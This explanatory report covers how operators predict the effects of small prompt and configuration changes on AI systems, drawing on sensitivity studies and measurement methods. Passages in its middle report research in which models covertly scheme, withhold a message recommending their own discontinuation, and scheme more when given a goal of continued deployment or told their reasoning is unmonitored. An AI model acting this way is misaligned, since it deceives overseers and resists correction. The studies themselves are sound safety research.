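# How well people who oversee AI systems anticipate the effects of small changes in inputs and settings

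## What does an operator need to know about an AI system's sensitivity?

Organisations that use AI systems seldom build them from nothing. They take an existing model, write instructions for it, choose some settings, and adjust both as complaints and new requirements come in. The people who configure, supervise or answer for an AI system in use are its operators. Sensitivity is how much a system's behaviour changes in response to a given adjustment. Adjustments that look similar in size can leave behaviour unchanged or alter it sharply, so operators have to judge the effect of an adjustment before they make it.

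In a hypothetical case, a shop employee maintains the instructions for a customer-support assistant. Customers complain that its answers are too long, so the employee adds the sentence, "Keep replies brief and friendly." The replies may get shorter with no other change. But the assistant may also stop mentioning the 30-day limit on returns, or begin to agree with customers who claim refunds that the shop doesn't owe them. The employee would like to know in advance which will happen, but can't find out by rereading the sentence.

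### What the employee is changing

The assistant is built on a language model, a program that computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next in a text. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. This picking, called sampling, usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. An employee who sees one odd reply after a change therefore cannot tell whether the change caused it. A behavioural shift is a change in how often, or how strongly, a system shows some behaviour, beyond this variation between runs.

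The probabilities are determined by the text so far and the very large set of numbers that training has fixed inside the model. Fine-tuning changes those numbers by training the model further on new examples, such as transcripts of the shop's best support conversations. The system prompt changes only the text, by adding standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's first message and that the customer often cannot see. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) places the system prompt above the user's messages in a hierarchy of authority, so a system prompt forbidding copyrighted content should lead the model to refuse a user who asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi. Models learn this hierarchy in training, however, and can fail to follow it. The configuration is everything set before a request arrives: the system prompt, the model version, the sampling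 settings, the tools, any fine-tuning and the reasoning effort (how much working-out the model does before it answers).

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, analysed 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. Most were leaked or reconstructed by outsiders, and nobody can confirm that those are accurate. Prompts for general chat assistants averaged about 5,600 words. Prompts for narrower embedded assistants, which the shop's more closely resembles, averaged about 1,400. The employee's five words would make up less than 0.1% of an average general prompt and less than 0.5% of an average embedded one.

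### Mental models

To predict what the five words will do, the employee has to rely on working beliefs about how the assistant behaves. Psychologists and designers call such beliefs a mental model. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that researchers use the term loosely and elicit mental models by methods too different to compare. They also give the example of a programmer who wrongly believes that an AI coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, a file that lists what version-control software should ignore. The programmer may then send confidential data to an outside company without knowing it.

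*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) distinguishes between a functional mental model, which is knowledge of what a system can do and how to use it, and a structural one, which is knowledge of how and why it works. Most people who use chatbots have only a functional model. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) attributes this to the feedback users get, since mental models are only as accurate as the feedback they are based on and a chat window shows only replies.

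The functional model is limited for questions of sensitivity because the employee built it by reading replies that the assistant gave under the old system prompt, and the new prompt has never run. Structural knowledge helps somewhat. Someone who knows that every word in the text can affect every later probability will understand why an instruction about tone might alter what the assistant promises about refunds, but can't tell from that alone whether it will. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes a good mental model as one that lets a user mentally simulate the system and know its limits and boundary conditions.

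### How small is a small change?

Sensitivity relates the size of a change to the size of the resulting shift in behaviour. The shift is easier to define. If the assistant promises an undue refund in 2% of the relevant conversations before the new sentence and in 9% after it, over enough conversations to rule out chance, the shift is seven percentage points. More generally, if B(c) is the rate of a behaviour under configuration c, replacing c with c′ produces a shift of B(c′) − B(c). The system is sensitive to that replacement if the shift is large while the distance between c and c′ is small. The measured shift applies only to one behaviour and one population of customers, so the same sentence might leave the accuracy of delivery dates unchanged.

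Distance is harder to define, because "small" has at least three meanings, and a change that is small in one sense is often large in another. A change can be small in wording, as when inserting "not" into an instruction adds one word and reverses the meaning. It can be small in meaning, as when the employee rewrites every line of the prompt in plainer English but intends to keep the meaning the same. It can also be small in effort. Neumann and colleagues point out that anyone with access can edit a system prompt instantly, whereas new code must be deployed and changing the model's own behaviour requires retraining. In July 2025 xAI revised the system prompt of its Grok chatbot several times within a single week, adding and removing lines about political incorrectness.

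An operator can change how a system behaves without changing any wording. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example from March 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lowered the default reasoning effort of its programming assistant, Claude Code, from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program look frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much less delay at medium effort. Users soon reported that the assistant felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the change about a month later. Fine-tuning can also have wider effects than intended. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, gives the company's present understanding that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. This is a stated belief rather than a measurement, though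 the company has experience training models.

The effect of a small change depends as much on the system as on the change. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) reports the results of appending the same instruction, on when to keep using a tool and when to switch, to the prompts of several models. One model's accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86, while that of two others barely changed. An operator can therefore learn only that a sentence is harmless for a given behaviour on a given system.

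### Two opposite errors

An operator may expect a small change to have little effect and get a large shift. Anthropic reported that in April 2026 it added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt, asking for at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After the release, engineers investigating complaints about quality ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two versions of the model, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it. The drop was modest, and Anthropic attributes the harm to the line in combination with other prompt changes. Still, specialists with favourable test results misjudged an instruction that a customer might have written.

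This error would leave the shop with refunds to honour and misinformed customers, and days might pass before somebody noticed. Aviation researchers have long called this kind of experience an automation surprise, meaning that an automated system does something its operator did not expect. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, trace such surprises to a gap between what crews think the automation is set up to do and what it does. Pilots typically asked "What is it doing now?", and they usually discovered the gap from the movement of the aircraft rather than from their displays.

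The opposite error is to expect fragility where there is none. An employee who makes it runs a full round of tests for every trivial edit, or leaves a bad prompt alone for fear of breaking it. Even justified testing takes a lot of work. Anthropic has since committed to running a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to adding waiting periods and gradual releases where a change might reduce intelligence. A company with a large user base can manage that, but a business with one part-time maintainer might stop improving its assistant and let old instructions pile up. Patsakis and colleagues classify stale references and contradictory directives in system prompts as technical debt, though they do not ask whether fear of editing put them there. Woods and Sarter heard about similar restraint from airline training managers, one of whom told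 them, "Well, we don't use those features or capabilities." Some of that restraint was surely prudent, but it also meant that airlines were paying for functions nobody used.

An operator who overestimates a model's sensitivity will be too cautious about the unwanted effects of a change and too confident about the intended ones. The overconfidence does more harm. Suppose the employee adds "Never promise a refund" and then stops checking refund conversations. If the shop's model responds as little as the two that ignored the instruction about tools, the new sentence won't prevent such promises, and the employee will no longer be checking for them.

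### Three abilities

"Understanding sensitivity" can refer to several abilities, some much harder than others. The most basic is knowing that small changes can matter at all. An operator can learn this from a single news story, and without it has no reason to test anything. But it doesn't help the employee decide what to test in a week with ten edits and time to test only two. That requires a second ability, telling which changes matter, such as whether the line about friendliness needs testing more than the reordered paragraph on delivery times.

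Predicting the direction and size of a shift is more demanding still. The employee would have to say something like "undue refund promises will go up by about five points", and such a forecast can get the sign, the size or the choice of behaviour to watch wrong. The last error is easy to overlook. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports experiments in which some prompts changed behaviour systematically without a uniform gain in accuracy. For example, a prompt could change which supporting facts a model relied on while the quality of its answers stayed nearly the same. An operator who forecasts only whether the assistant will get better or worse would miss such a shift.

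In the two Anthropic episodes, staff had some of these abilities but not others. They knew that a line in a system prompt can matter, since they spent weeks testing one, but they misjudged what that line would do. With reasoning effort, they predicted the direction of the effect and roughly its size, but misjudged how much the loss would matter to users. Evidence that people have one of these abilities is therefore weak evidence that they have the next.

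### Who the operators are

The word "operator" has several official meanings. Anthropic's constitution uses it for the companies and individuals who build on Anthropic's models, usually through the system prompt, and who often do not watch the resulting conversations as they happen. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EU's data protection supervisor, uses it only for a trained person who supervises a system and has the authority to override it. The EU's AI Act has the broadest definition, covering providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors (European Commission, *Article 3*), though an importer may never touch a setting. The people whose foresight matters here are those who can change a configuration or have to answer for its results. They fall into four groups with very different views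 of the system.

| Operator | Can usually change | Can usually see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Training, model versions, defaults, top-level instructions | Internal tests, the model's workings | What each business needs from the model |
| Deploying business | Its own system prompt, tools, settings, choice of model | Its own instructions and records of conversations | The developer's training and unpublished tests |
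| Supervising professional | Individual outputs, by overriding or stopping them; sometimes the system prompt | The cases in front of them | Often the configuration, and edits to it |
| User who builds a chatbot | Their own instructions | Those instructions and the replies | Instructions from the platform and the developer |

The shop's employee belongs to the second group. Neumann and colleagues call members of the last group "novice developers": they write their own system prompt, but it ranks below instructions that they can neither inspect nor modify. Published prompts give outsiders only some of this information. Patsakis and colleagues compared the prompts that Anthropic publishes for five Claude models with leaked versions. The published prompts averaged about 3,100 words and the leaked ones about 20,200, and most of the extra text concerned tools. If the leaks are accurate, an outsider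 who relies on the published prompt sees only a fraction of the text that the model receives.

Formal expectations are highest for professionals who supervise AI systems. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people assigned to oversight be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect unexpected performance, and override or stop the system. TechDispatch warns against assuming that human operators know what to do, are able to do it and have the authority to decide. Some professionals now configure systems as well as supervise them. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) follows an AI assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate possible cyberattacks and could rewrite the assistant's system prompt without involving its developers. In 55 cases handled under prompts the analysts had written, the closing report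 kept a median of 98% of the assistant's draft, compared with 70% in 38 cases under the original default prompt. The analysts chose when to use their own prompts, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the cases or the analysts' pride in having written the prompts.

An assistant's behaviour can also shift because of changes the operator did not make. A developer can alter a default setting or retire a model version, and a colleague can edit the system prompt. If one of these changes happens in the same week as the five-word edit, the shop's employee may wrongly blame the edit for the shift.

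## How sensitive are AI systems to small changes?

Researchers can separate the effect of an edit from chance and from other changes more easily than the shop's employee can, because they hold the model fixed, vary one thing and repeat the test many times. An operator's expectations would have to match their findings to be accurate. In these tests, rewording a prompt has changed some results by tens of percentage points and barely changed others.

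### Three measures

The simplest measure is the share of answers that flip. A researcher puts n questions to a model under prompt p, puts them again under a reworded prompt p′, and counts the answers that differ:

F(p, p′) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[a(p, xᵢ) ≠ a(p′, xᵢ)]

Here a(p, xᵢ) is the answer to question xᵢ under prompt p, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. Answers can flip without changing accuracy. If 10 answers in 100 go from right to wrong and another 10 go from wrong to right, F is 20% but accuracy stays the same. Only flips beyond the number that occur when the same prompt is run twice count as sensitivity.

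A second measure is the spread between the best and the worst of a set P of equivalent prompts:

Spread = max A(p) − min A(p), for p in P

A(p) is the accuracy, or the rate of some behaviour, under prompt p. The spread describes the worst case. Adding prompts to the set can increase it but never reduce it, so a spread over 500 wordings is not comparable with a spread over five.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) proposed an index based on probabilities, in *POSIX*. Take N prompts x₁ to x_N with the same intent, and let yⱼ be the model's reply to xⱼ, with a length of Lⱼ tokens (words or word fragments). The index compares how probable each reply is under its own prompt and under every other prompt in the set:

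POSIX = 1/(N(N−1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · |log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) )|

If a 20-token reply becomes 7.4 times less likely under another wording, it contributes 0.1 to the index, which is the natural logarithm of 7.4 (about 2) divided by 20. The researchers then average the result over many sets of prompts. An index of zero means that wording does not affect the probabilities. The index can detect a change in probabilities even when the answer stays the same, but this helps researchers more than operators, because many commercial services do not provide the probabilities.

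### From the early findings to 2026

Models looked erratic in the first systematic studies. Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, spacing and capital letters, and found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model from 2023, varied by up to 76 percentage points. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, reported that adding a space to the end of a prompt or a greeting to its start could change a model's answer.

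*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how 50 open models responded to minor changes in the templates around multiple-choice questions. Larger models and models fine-tuned to follow instructions were less sensitive, and worked examples in the prompt also reduced sensitivity. Mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of their network for each token, were generally more sensitive than models that run all of it. Chatterjee and colleagues had earlier found, using their own index, that worked examples reduced sensitivity but that neither size nor instruction tuning reliably did. The two groups tested different models with different measures, so the assumption that larger models are less sensitive is only a reasonable default.

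Fine-tuned models can still be very sensitive to wording. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) studied models as annotators, which label texts for later analysis. They asked a model to take an investor's viewpoint, read descriptions of two business models, and say which was more likely to succeed, answering only "A" or "B". They kept the descriptions the same, changed the question, and ran each version 20 times.

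| Edit to the question | Same meaning intended? | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Yes | 3.2 (not significant) |
| Verbs turned into nouns | Yes | 16.5 |
| Clauses restructured | Yes | 8.4 to 28.1, depending on the comparison wording |
| "More likely to succeed" becomes "a better idea" | No | 0.3 (not significant) |
| "More likely to succeed" becomes "better written" | No | 12.7 |
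| Unknown backer becomes a famous one | No | 12.7 to 13.2 |
| Investor's viewpoint becomes founder's | No | 15.8 |
| Founder's viewpoint becomes environmental activist's | No | 85.1 |

How much the meaning changed is a poor guide to these shifts. Changing the quality asked about from likely success to being a good idea made no measurable difference, while reordering the clauses of one question moved the result by up to 28 points. The synonym result is weaker than it looks, because 20 runs per version can miss a small effect. All the figures also come from a preliminary draft and from one pair of texts, on a choice where the model could plausibly go either way. They show that structure can matter more than vocabulary, but not how often it does.

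Camuffo and colleagues also sent GPT-4o the same request 100 times. The probability it gave to option A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Someone who tests an edit with one request before it and one after could therefore miss a real shift of eight percentage points, or see a 20-point shift when the edit had no effect.

### What happens inside the model

Two papers from 2026 offer explanations. Qin and colleagues break a model's score on a question into contributions from groups of words. The score v is the log-odds that the model gives the right answer. They hide words from the question in every possible combination, record v each time, and define an interaction as the part of the score that appears only when a particular group of words is present together. For the idiom "green hand", which means a beginner, the interaction is:

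I(green, hand) = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

For any group S, the formula becomes I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|S′|) v(S′), summed over all subsets S′ of S. The score of the fully hidden question plus all the interactions equals the full score.

In one example, the model had to pick the animal that does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its choice from the right option to a wrong one. The interaction of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across the samples where an answer changed, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign and fewer than 7% stayed stable. Most strong interactions were unstable even where the answer stayed the same.

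Qin and colleagues turn this into an index by averaging |I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|)/2) over the strong interactions, where I and I′ are the values under the two templates. The index runs from 0 to 2, and any interaction that changes sign scores 2. The features that made models steadier all worked mainly on interactions between few words, and interactions between many words remained the most sensitive. If this carries over from multiple-choice questions to standing instructions, a refund rule with two exceptions would be more sensitive to rewording than a rule that depends on one phrase.

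The decomposition is an algebraic identity, so the fact that it adds up exactly for any model is no evidence that models compute in this way. The strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduce the score, which is better evidence. It is also harder than the paper implies to interpret cases where the interactions change but the answer doesn't, because changes in different interactions can cancel out, and this does not harm an operator who cares only about the answer.

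Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look at distances instead. A model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, a vector, and transforms it layer by layer. If h₀ and h₁ are the vectors for two prompts with the same meaning, and π is the probability of a given next token, then to a first approximation:

|log π(h₁) − log π(h₀)| ≤ ‖gradient at h₀‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The gradient measures how steeply the log probability changes as the vector moves. If either the gradient or the distance between the two prompts' vectors were close to zero, the bound would be too, and the prompts would have to produce nearly the same probability. An image classifier that Liu and Chu trained for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together over most of its layers. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from near zero to about 70 across the layers,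 and the bound grew with it. When Liu and Chu made the two vectors identical at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell.

This explanation has gaps. A high upper bound allows large differences but does not guarantee them, although Liu and Chu did find that the bound correlates strongly with an existing sensitivity score. The approximation holds for vectors that are close together, but their main finding is that the vectors move apart. They also scaled the vectors to a common length for the image classifier but not for the language models, as the distance of 70 shows, so part of the growth may only reflect longer vectors in deeper layers. Their largest model had four billion parameters. They also report that the template around a question usually influences the model's raw scores more than the question itself does, which bears directly on configuration.

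Neither paper gives operators a way to predict a sentence's effect on an AI system by reading it, but both make it less surprising that changing the capitalization can alter an answer.

### Sensitivity is selective

Flipped answers to quiz questions are weak evidence of whether a customer-support assistant will break its rules. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute gathered more relevant evidence by measuring unsanctioned behaviour, in which a model acts on its own in ways that people would disapprove of, such as withholding a message that recommends discontinuing the model. They built 11 simulated workplaces, varied 12 features of each at random, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, the newest of which were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Another language model judged each run against a written description of the behaviour.

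They then fitted a regression on the log-odds of unsanctioned behaviour:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

P is the probability of the behaviour, b is a starting level, and each c is the effect of one feature F. On this scale, doubling the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. The same effect therefore moves the rate by more percentage points when the behaviour is evenly balanced than when it is rare, which may partly explain why a forced choice between two business models shifted so much.

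The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making that goal conflict with what people wanted, telling the model to avoid actions people would disapprove of, and telling it to act alone or to consult. The name of the tag for the model's reasoning had very little effect. Järviniemi and colleagues also varied details specific to each workplace. Minor changes, such as rephrasing the user's instructions, had practically no influence, but details relevant to the task, such as how serious an incident had to be before the model should report it, had large effects.

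For operators, the rephrasing result is the most encouraging one available, since it suggests that rules of conduct still work after light editing. However, it comes from an appendix, not the main analysis. Many combinations of model and workplace produced no unsanctioned behaviour (GPT-5 showed it in only one of the 11 workplaces), and where a behaviour never occurs, every rewording will look harmless. The researchers had also adjusted the workplaces until unsanctioned behaviour appeared, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

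Even large effects varied across models and workplaces. Significant effects of goals and goal conflicts went in the expected direction 92% of the time. But for the more capable half of the models, the effect of goals shrank greatly when the researchers left out four workplaces where it was debatable whether the act was "unsanctioned". In one of these, recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending an email as told. Adding irrelevant material to the workplace increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and had almost no effect on Google's. For a few combinations that the researchers examined closely, a regression with all these features and the workplace-specific ones captured on average about half of the predictable variation. An operator who knew the separate effect of every feature would therefore still be missing much of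 what determines behaviour.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compared how added statements of similar length affected scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that conflicts with the assigned one. It used 400 simulated tasks and five older models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, o1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With no added goal or pressure, the study's judge found scheming in 22% to 32% of runs. A statement that failure would have bad consequences, such as the end of the agent's contract, raised the rate by 2 to 8.5 percentage points. A stated long-term goal, such as ensuring its own continued deployment, raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in the two Qwen models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An operator might well have expected scheming to fall when the agent was told that its actions were monitored but its thoughts were not, but the rate rose by five to six points in o1, o4-mini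 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The absolute rates are not very reliable. Ruan and colleagues checked their judge, itself a language model, against human labels. Its accuracy and its precision (the share of flagged runs that people also called scheming) were both 83.03%, and it missed no scheming. All three results can be true only if the judge flagged every run in the sample, so the check gives no evidence that it can recognize a run without scheming. The researchers had also kept only tasks in which at least one model schemed when given a goal and a hint, which probably inflates the apparent effect of goals. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 40 points, and Järviniemi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction.

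Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, tested wording in a more ordinary setting by giving ten models a folder of public-service records, such as ward staffing tables or budget proposals, and varying how open the instructions were. Under open instructions such as "Do what you want," 18.7% of runs produced a document or a self-chosen task. An explicit request for a short summary raised this to 86.0%, while the share of runs that read the records fell from 96.9% to 50.0%. An intermediate instruction to look at the files and see what needed doing had almost no effect. In the nine models that could be compared, the share of each outcome stayed within two percentage points of its value under the open instructions. A manager would probably see the intermediate instruction as much closer to an assignment than to an invitation to do anything at all.

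Researchers also tested four rewordings of the open instructions on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 320 runs. The kind of files each model wrote stayed the same. Llama's were generic filler, and Qwen's contained content that agreed with the records. But how often the models produced output or asked for an instruction varied considerably. Llama produced something in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording and the scenario. In the education scenario, Qwen said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original wording, in none under one rewording and in all under another.

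Kozachek and Srivastava also ran one unchanged instruction a second time, with the same random seeds (the numbers that fix the sequence of chance choices). Llama's rate rose from 53% to 100%, and its most common outcome changed from writing nothing to writing filler. This shift is as large as the one they had attributed to rewording in the same scenario, so the earlier results don't prove that wording drives the rates. With 10 or 15 runs per wording, their data support the claim about the kind of output better than any claim about how much wording changes the rate.

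### Settings other than wording

Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. If the model gives token t the raw score z, the probability of choosing it is:

P(t) = exp(z/T) / Σ exp(z′/T), summed over all tokens in the vocabulary

As the temperature T approaches zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Operators often lower the temperature to make a system predictable. This reduces variation between runs, but it can make the system more sensitive to edits. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of answer A at T = 1 from 51% to 49%, with B as the only alternative. Near T = 0, the same edit switches the system from always answering A to always answering B. Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee repeatable results. Camuffo and colleagues found the same 24-point range in GPT-4o's probabilities at that setting, and attribute it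 to hardware and rounding.

Quantisation means storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision so that it runs faster and costs less to run. *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) showed that a quantised model can match the original's accuracy while giving different answers to many questions.

There is little evidence on the effects of changing reasoning effort, and even less on the effects of changing tools. Anthropic's internal tests before it changed Claude Code's default effort indicated a slight loss of quality, but they covered only one product. Camuffo and colleagues found that models built to reason before answering were no more consistent than others, though they compared different models rather than one model at several levels of effort. Kozachek and Srivastava gave every model the same seven actions, and Ruan and colleagues chose tools to suit each task, so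 neither study shows the effect of adding or removing a single tool.

Kozachek and Srivastava varied what the tools gave access to by comparing their record folders with a nearly empty workspace. The average share of productive runs changed little, from 16.0% to 18.7%. But Claude Sonnet 4's share rose by 21.6 points and Llama's fell by 15.4, so an operator who relied on the average would misjudge the effect on both models.

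Changing the model version can affect results more than any edit to the prompt. On the business-model question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose B in 85% of runs, and its answers agreed with those of Claude Sonnet 4 only 35% of the time. The two OpenAI models in the test, GPT-4o and o4-mini, showed the same overall pattern of choices. When Kozachek and Srivastava had to replace Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of runs with a file that contradicted the records rose from 13% to 40% under the same instruction. That comparison covers only 15 runs per model, and the newer model ran through different software with no control over temperature.

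### Is the sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. Many benchmarks search a reply for an exact string, or compare the probabilities of the answer options without using a reply. If a new prompt template leads a model to write "the second option" instead of "B", an exact-match scorer marks a correct answer as wrong. Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and used a language model to judge whether each answer was correct in substance. Scores then varied substantially less between templates, and the ranking of the models became more consistent.

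The argument considerably weakens the early findings. It also applies to the two papers on mechanisms, since both use the probability of a designated answer token. Järviniemi and colleagues' result fits the argument well, because rephrasing made practically no difference when a judge read the answers for substance.

Misread answers don't explain all of the measured sensitivity. Camuffo and colleagues allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, so there was no free text to misread, and turning verbs into nouns still moved the result by 16.5 points. The forced choice could itself have produced an artefact, and the same paper offers some evidence for this. When asked whether one business model was better than the other, GPT-4o-mini almost always answered "No", but it leaned towards yes when it could reply on a five-point scale or with a probability. Judges also make errors, as the check in *SchemeArena*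 shows, and a lenient judge could hide real differences between replies.

Part of this dispute doesn't matter to operators, because their systems sometimes include a strict scoring rule. If the shop's software issues a refund whenever a reply contains the word "approved", a new phrasing with the same meaning will cause real failures. Where people read the replies, Hua and colleagues' result is the better guide. Their argument also doesn't cast doubt on the effects of changing goals, roles and explicit tasks, since those edits change what the model is asked to do.

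| Kind of change | Typical effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing, capitals, separators | Up to 76 accuracy points in a small 2023 model; generally less in larger, instruction-tuned models | Good for open models on multiple-choice tests, where scoring explains part of it; weak for current commercial models |
| Synonyms | About 3 points, not significant | Weak: one pair of texts |
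| Restructured sentences | 8 to 28 points on a forced choice | Weak: one pair of texts |
| Light rephrasing, effect on unsanctioned behaviour | Practically none | Moderate: many models, but a secondary result in artificial settings |
| Rewording of open-ended instructions | Kind of output stable, rates unstable | Weak: two small models, and repeated runs vary as much |
| Assigned role or viewpoint | 16 to 85 points | Weak on size: one pair of texts |
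| Stated goal | More than 40 points in older models; uneven in newer ones | Moderate: two large studies agree on direction, both in settings built to elicit misbehaviour |
| Pressure or threat | 2 to 8.5 points; direction varies by model | Moderate |
| Explicit task in place of an open invitation | Productive runs rise from 19% to 86% | Moderate: ten models, four scenarios |
| Temperature | Alters variation between runs; zero does not remove it | Moderate for the mechanism; little measurement |
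| Quantisation | Answers flip while average accuracy holds | Moderate: older models |
| Reasoning effort | Slight loss of quality at a lower setting | Weak: one company's account |
| Available tools | Unknown | No isolated measurement in these studies |
| Model version | From no visible change to a reversed preference | Moderate that it can matter; weak on size |

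## How is an operator's understanding measured?

A study of operators needs both a measurement of how a model responds to an edit and a prediction that a person made before seeing the result. The measurement is the reference standard, and the distance between it and the prediction is the person's calibration error. In an ideal test of the shop's employee, a researcher would show the employee the old system prompt and the five new words, ask by how many percentage points undue refund promises will rise or fall, run both versions on the same few thousand customer messages, and compare the answer with the result. Most studies use other questions, so it matters which of the three abilities each study tests: knowing that small changes can matter, telling which ones do, or predicting the direction and size of a shift.

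### Rating what a system prompt will produce

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) recruited 80 people in the United States online and asked them to write a system prompt for a chatbot that gives emotional support. Before chatting with it, each participant predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how strongly the prompt would bring out each of eight traits, such as empathy, formality and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The researchers compared the predictions with scores computed from the model's activations, the numbers it produces internally while it processes text.

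In their 2026 trial, Karny and colleagues gave 246 participants ready-made prompts for an assistant and a role-playing character, both running on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Participants rated six traits from -10 to +10 after reading a prompt and again after chatting for ten minutes.

Rating traits resembles an operator's work because participants read or write a system prompt and predict what it will do. But each rating covers a single configuration, so a participant could rate a prompt accurately without knowing what deleting one line would do. In the 2025 study, participants could revise their prompts and the software logged every revision, but they gave their ratings only once, before the chat. One participant wrote afterwards that changing the prompt "completely changed the character more than I anticipated." The researchers could have measured that error by collecting new ratings after each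 revision.

Other fixed-state tests ask about competence. Carlini (2023), in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, published an online game in which players forecast how well GPT-4 would do on various questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question x correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question x′, and revised their estimate. The change in belief is:

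Δ = b(x | x′) − b(x)

Here b(x) is the participant's first estimate and b(x | x′) is the revised one. The model stays the same throughout, so Δ describes a change in the participant's estimate. This measure is still useful because the shop's employee built a mental model in much the same way, but the participants were judging hypothetical, unnamed models. In a pilot, most random pairs of questions left beliefs unchanged, so Vafa and colleagues chose pairs that were likely to change them. Their 18,972 examples therefore cannot show how often people revise their beliefs in ordinary use.

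### Predicting the answer to a changed question

In counterfactual simulation, a person sees a system's answer to one input and predicts its answer to a changed input. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports such a test with 28 volunteers and GPT-4. Each participant saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a short reason. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. The instructions told them to predict GPT-4's answer regardless of their own beliefs.

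The researchers made the follow-ups by replacing a key term with a related one, changing a quantifier (for example, from "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?"), adding background facts or reversing an assumption in the question. They also had language models write some. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% for reversed assumptions to 82% for changed quantifiers, where guessing gives 50%. An average over all types therefore depends heavily on how many follow-ups of each type a researcher includes.

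This design tests whether people can predict the effect of a change, but only for one case at a time and only for changes to the user's question. It mainly tests whether people can tell which changes matter. The instructions cannot fully prevent people from relying on their own knowledge of the subject. If GPT-4 is usually right, someone who knows that some birds fly can predict its answer without knowing anything about GPT-4. Researchers could separate knowledge of the subject from knowledge of the model by scoring predictions for cases in which the model is wrong.

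Hong and Roth also measured anchoring, the tendency to predict that the model will repeat its first answer. If aᵢ is the first answer in case i and ŷᵢ the predicted answer to the follow-up, then:

Anchoring = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = aᵢ]

Hong and Roth calculated this measure for language models taking the same test, but it would suit people equally well. Someone who repeats the model's first answer is predicting no change, so a high value may indicate that they underestimate the model's sensitivity. To find out, a researcher also has to know how often the model did repeat itself. Hong and Roth treat anchoring as clearly undesirable when the first answer was wrong. That is too strict for a test of prediction, since a model that gets one question wrong may well get a close variant wrong too.

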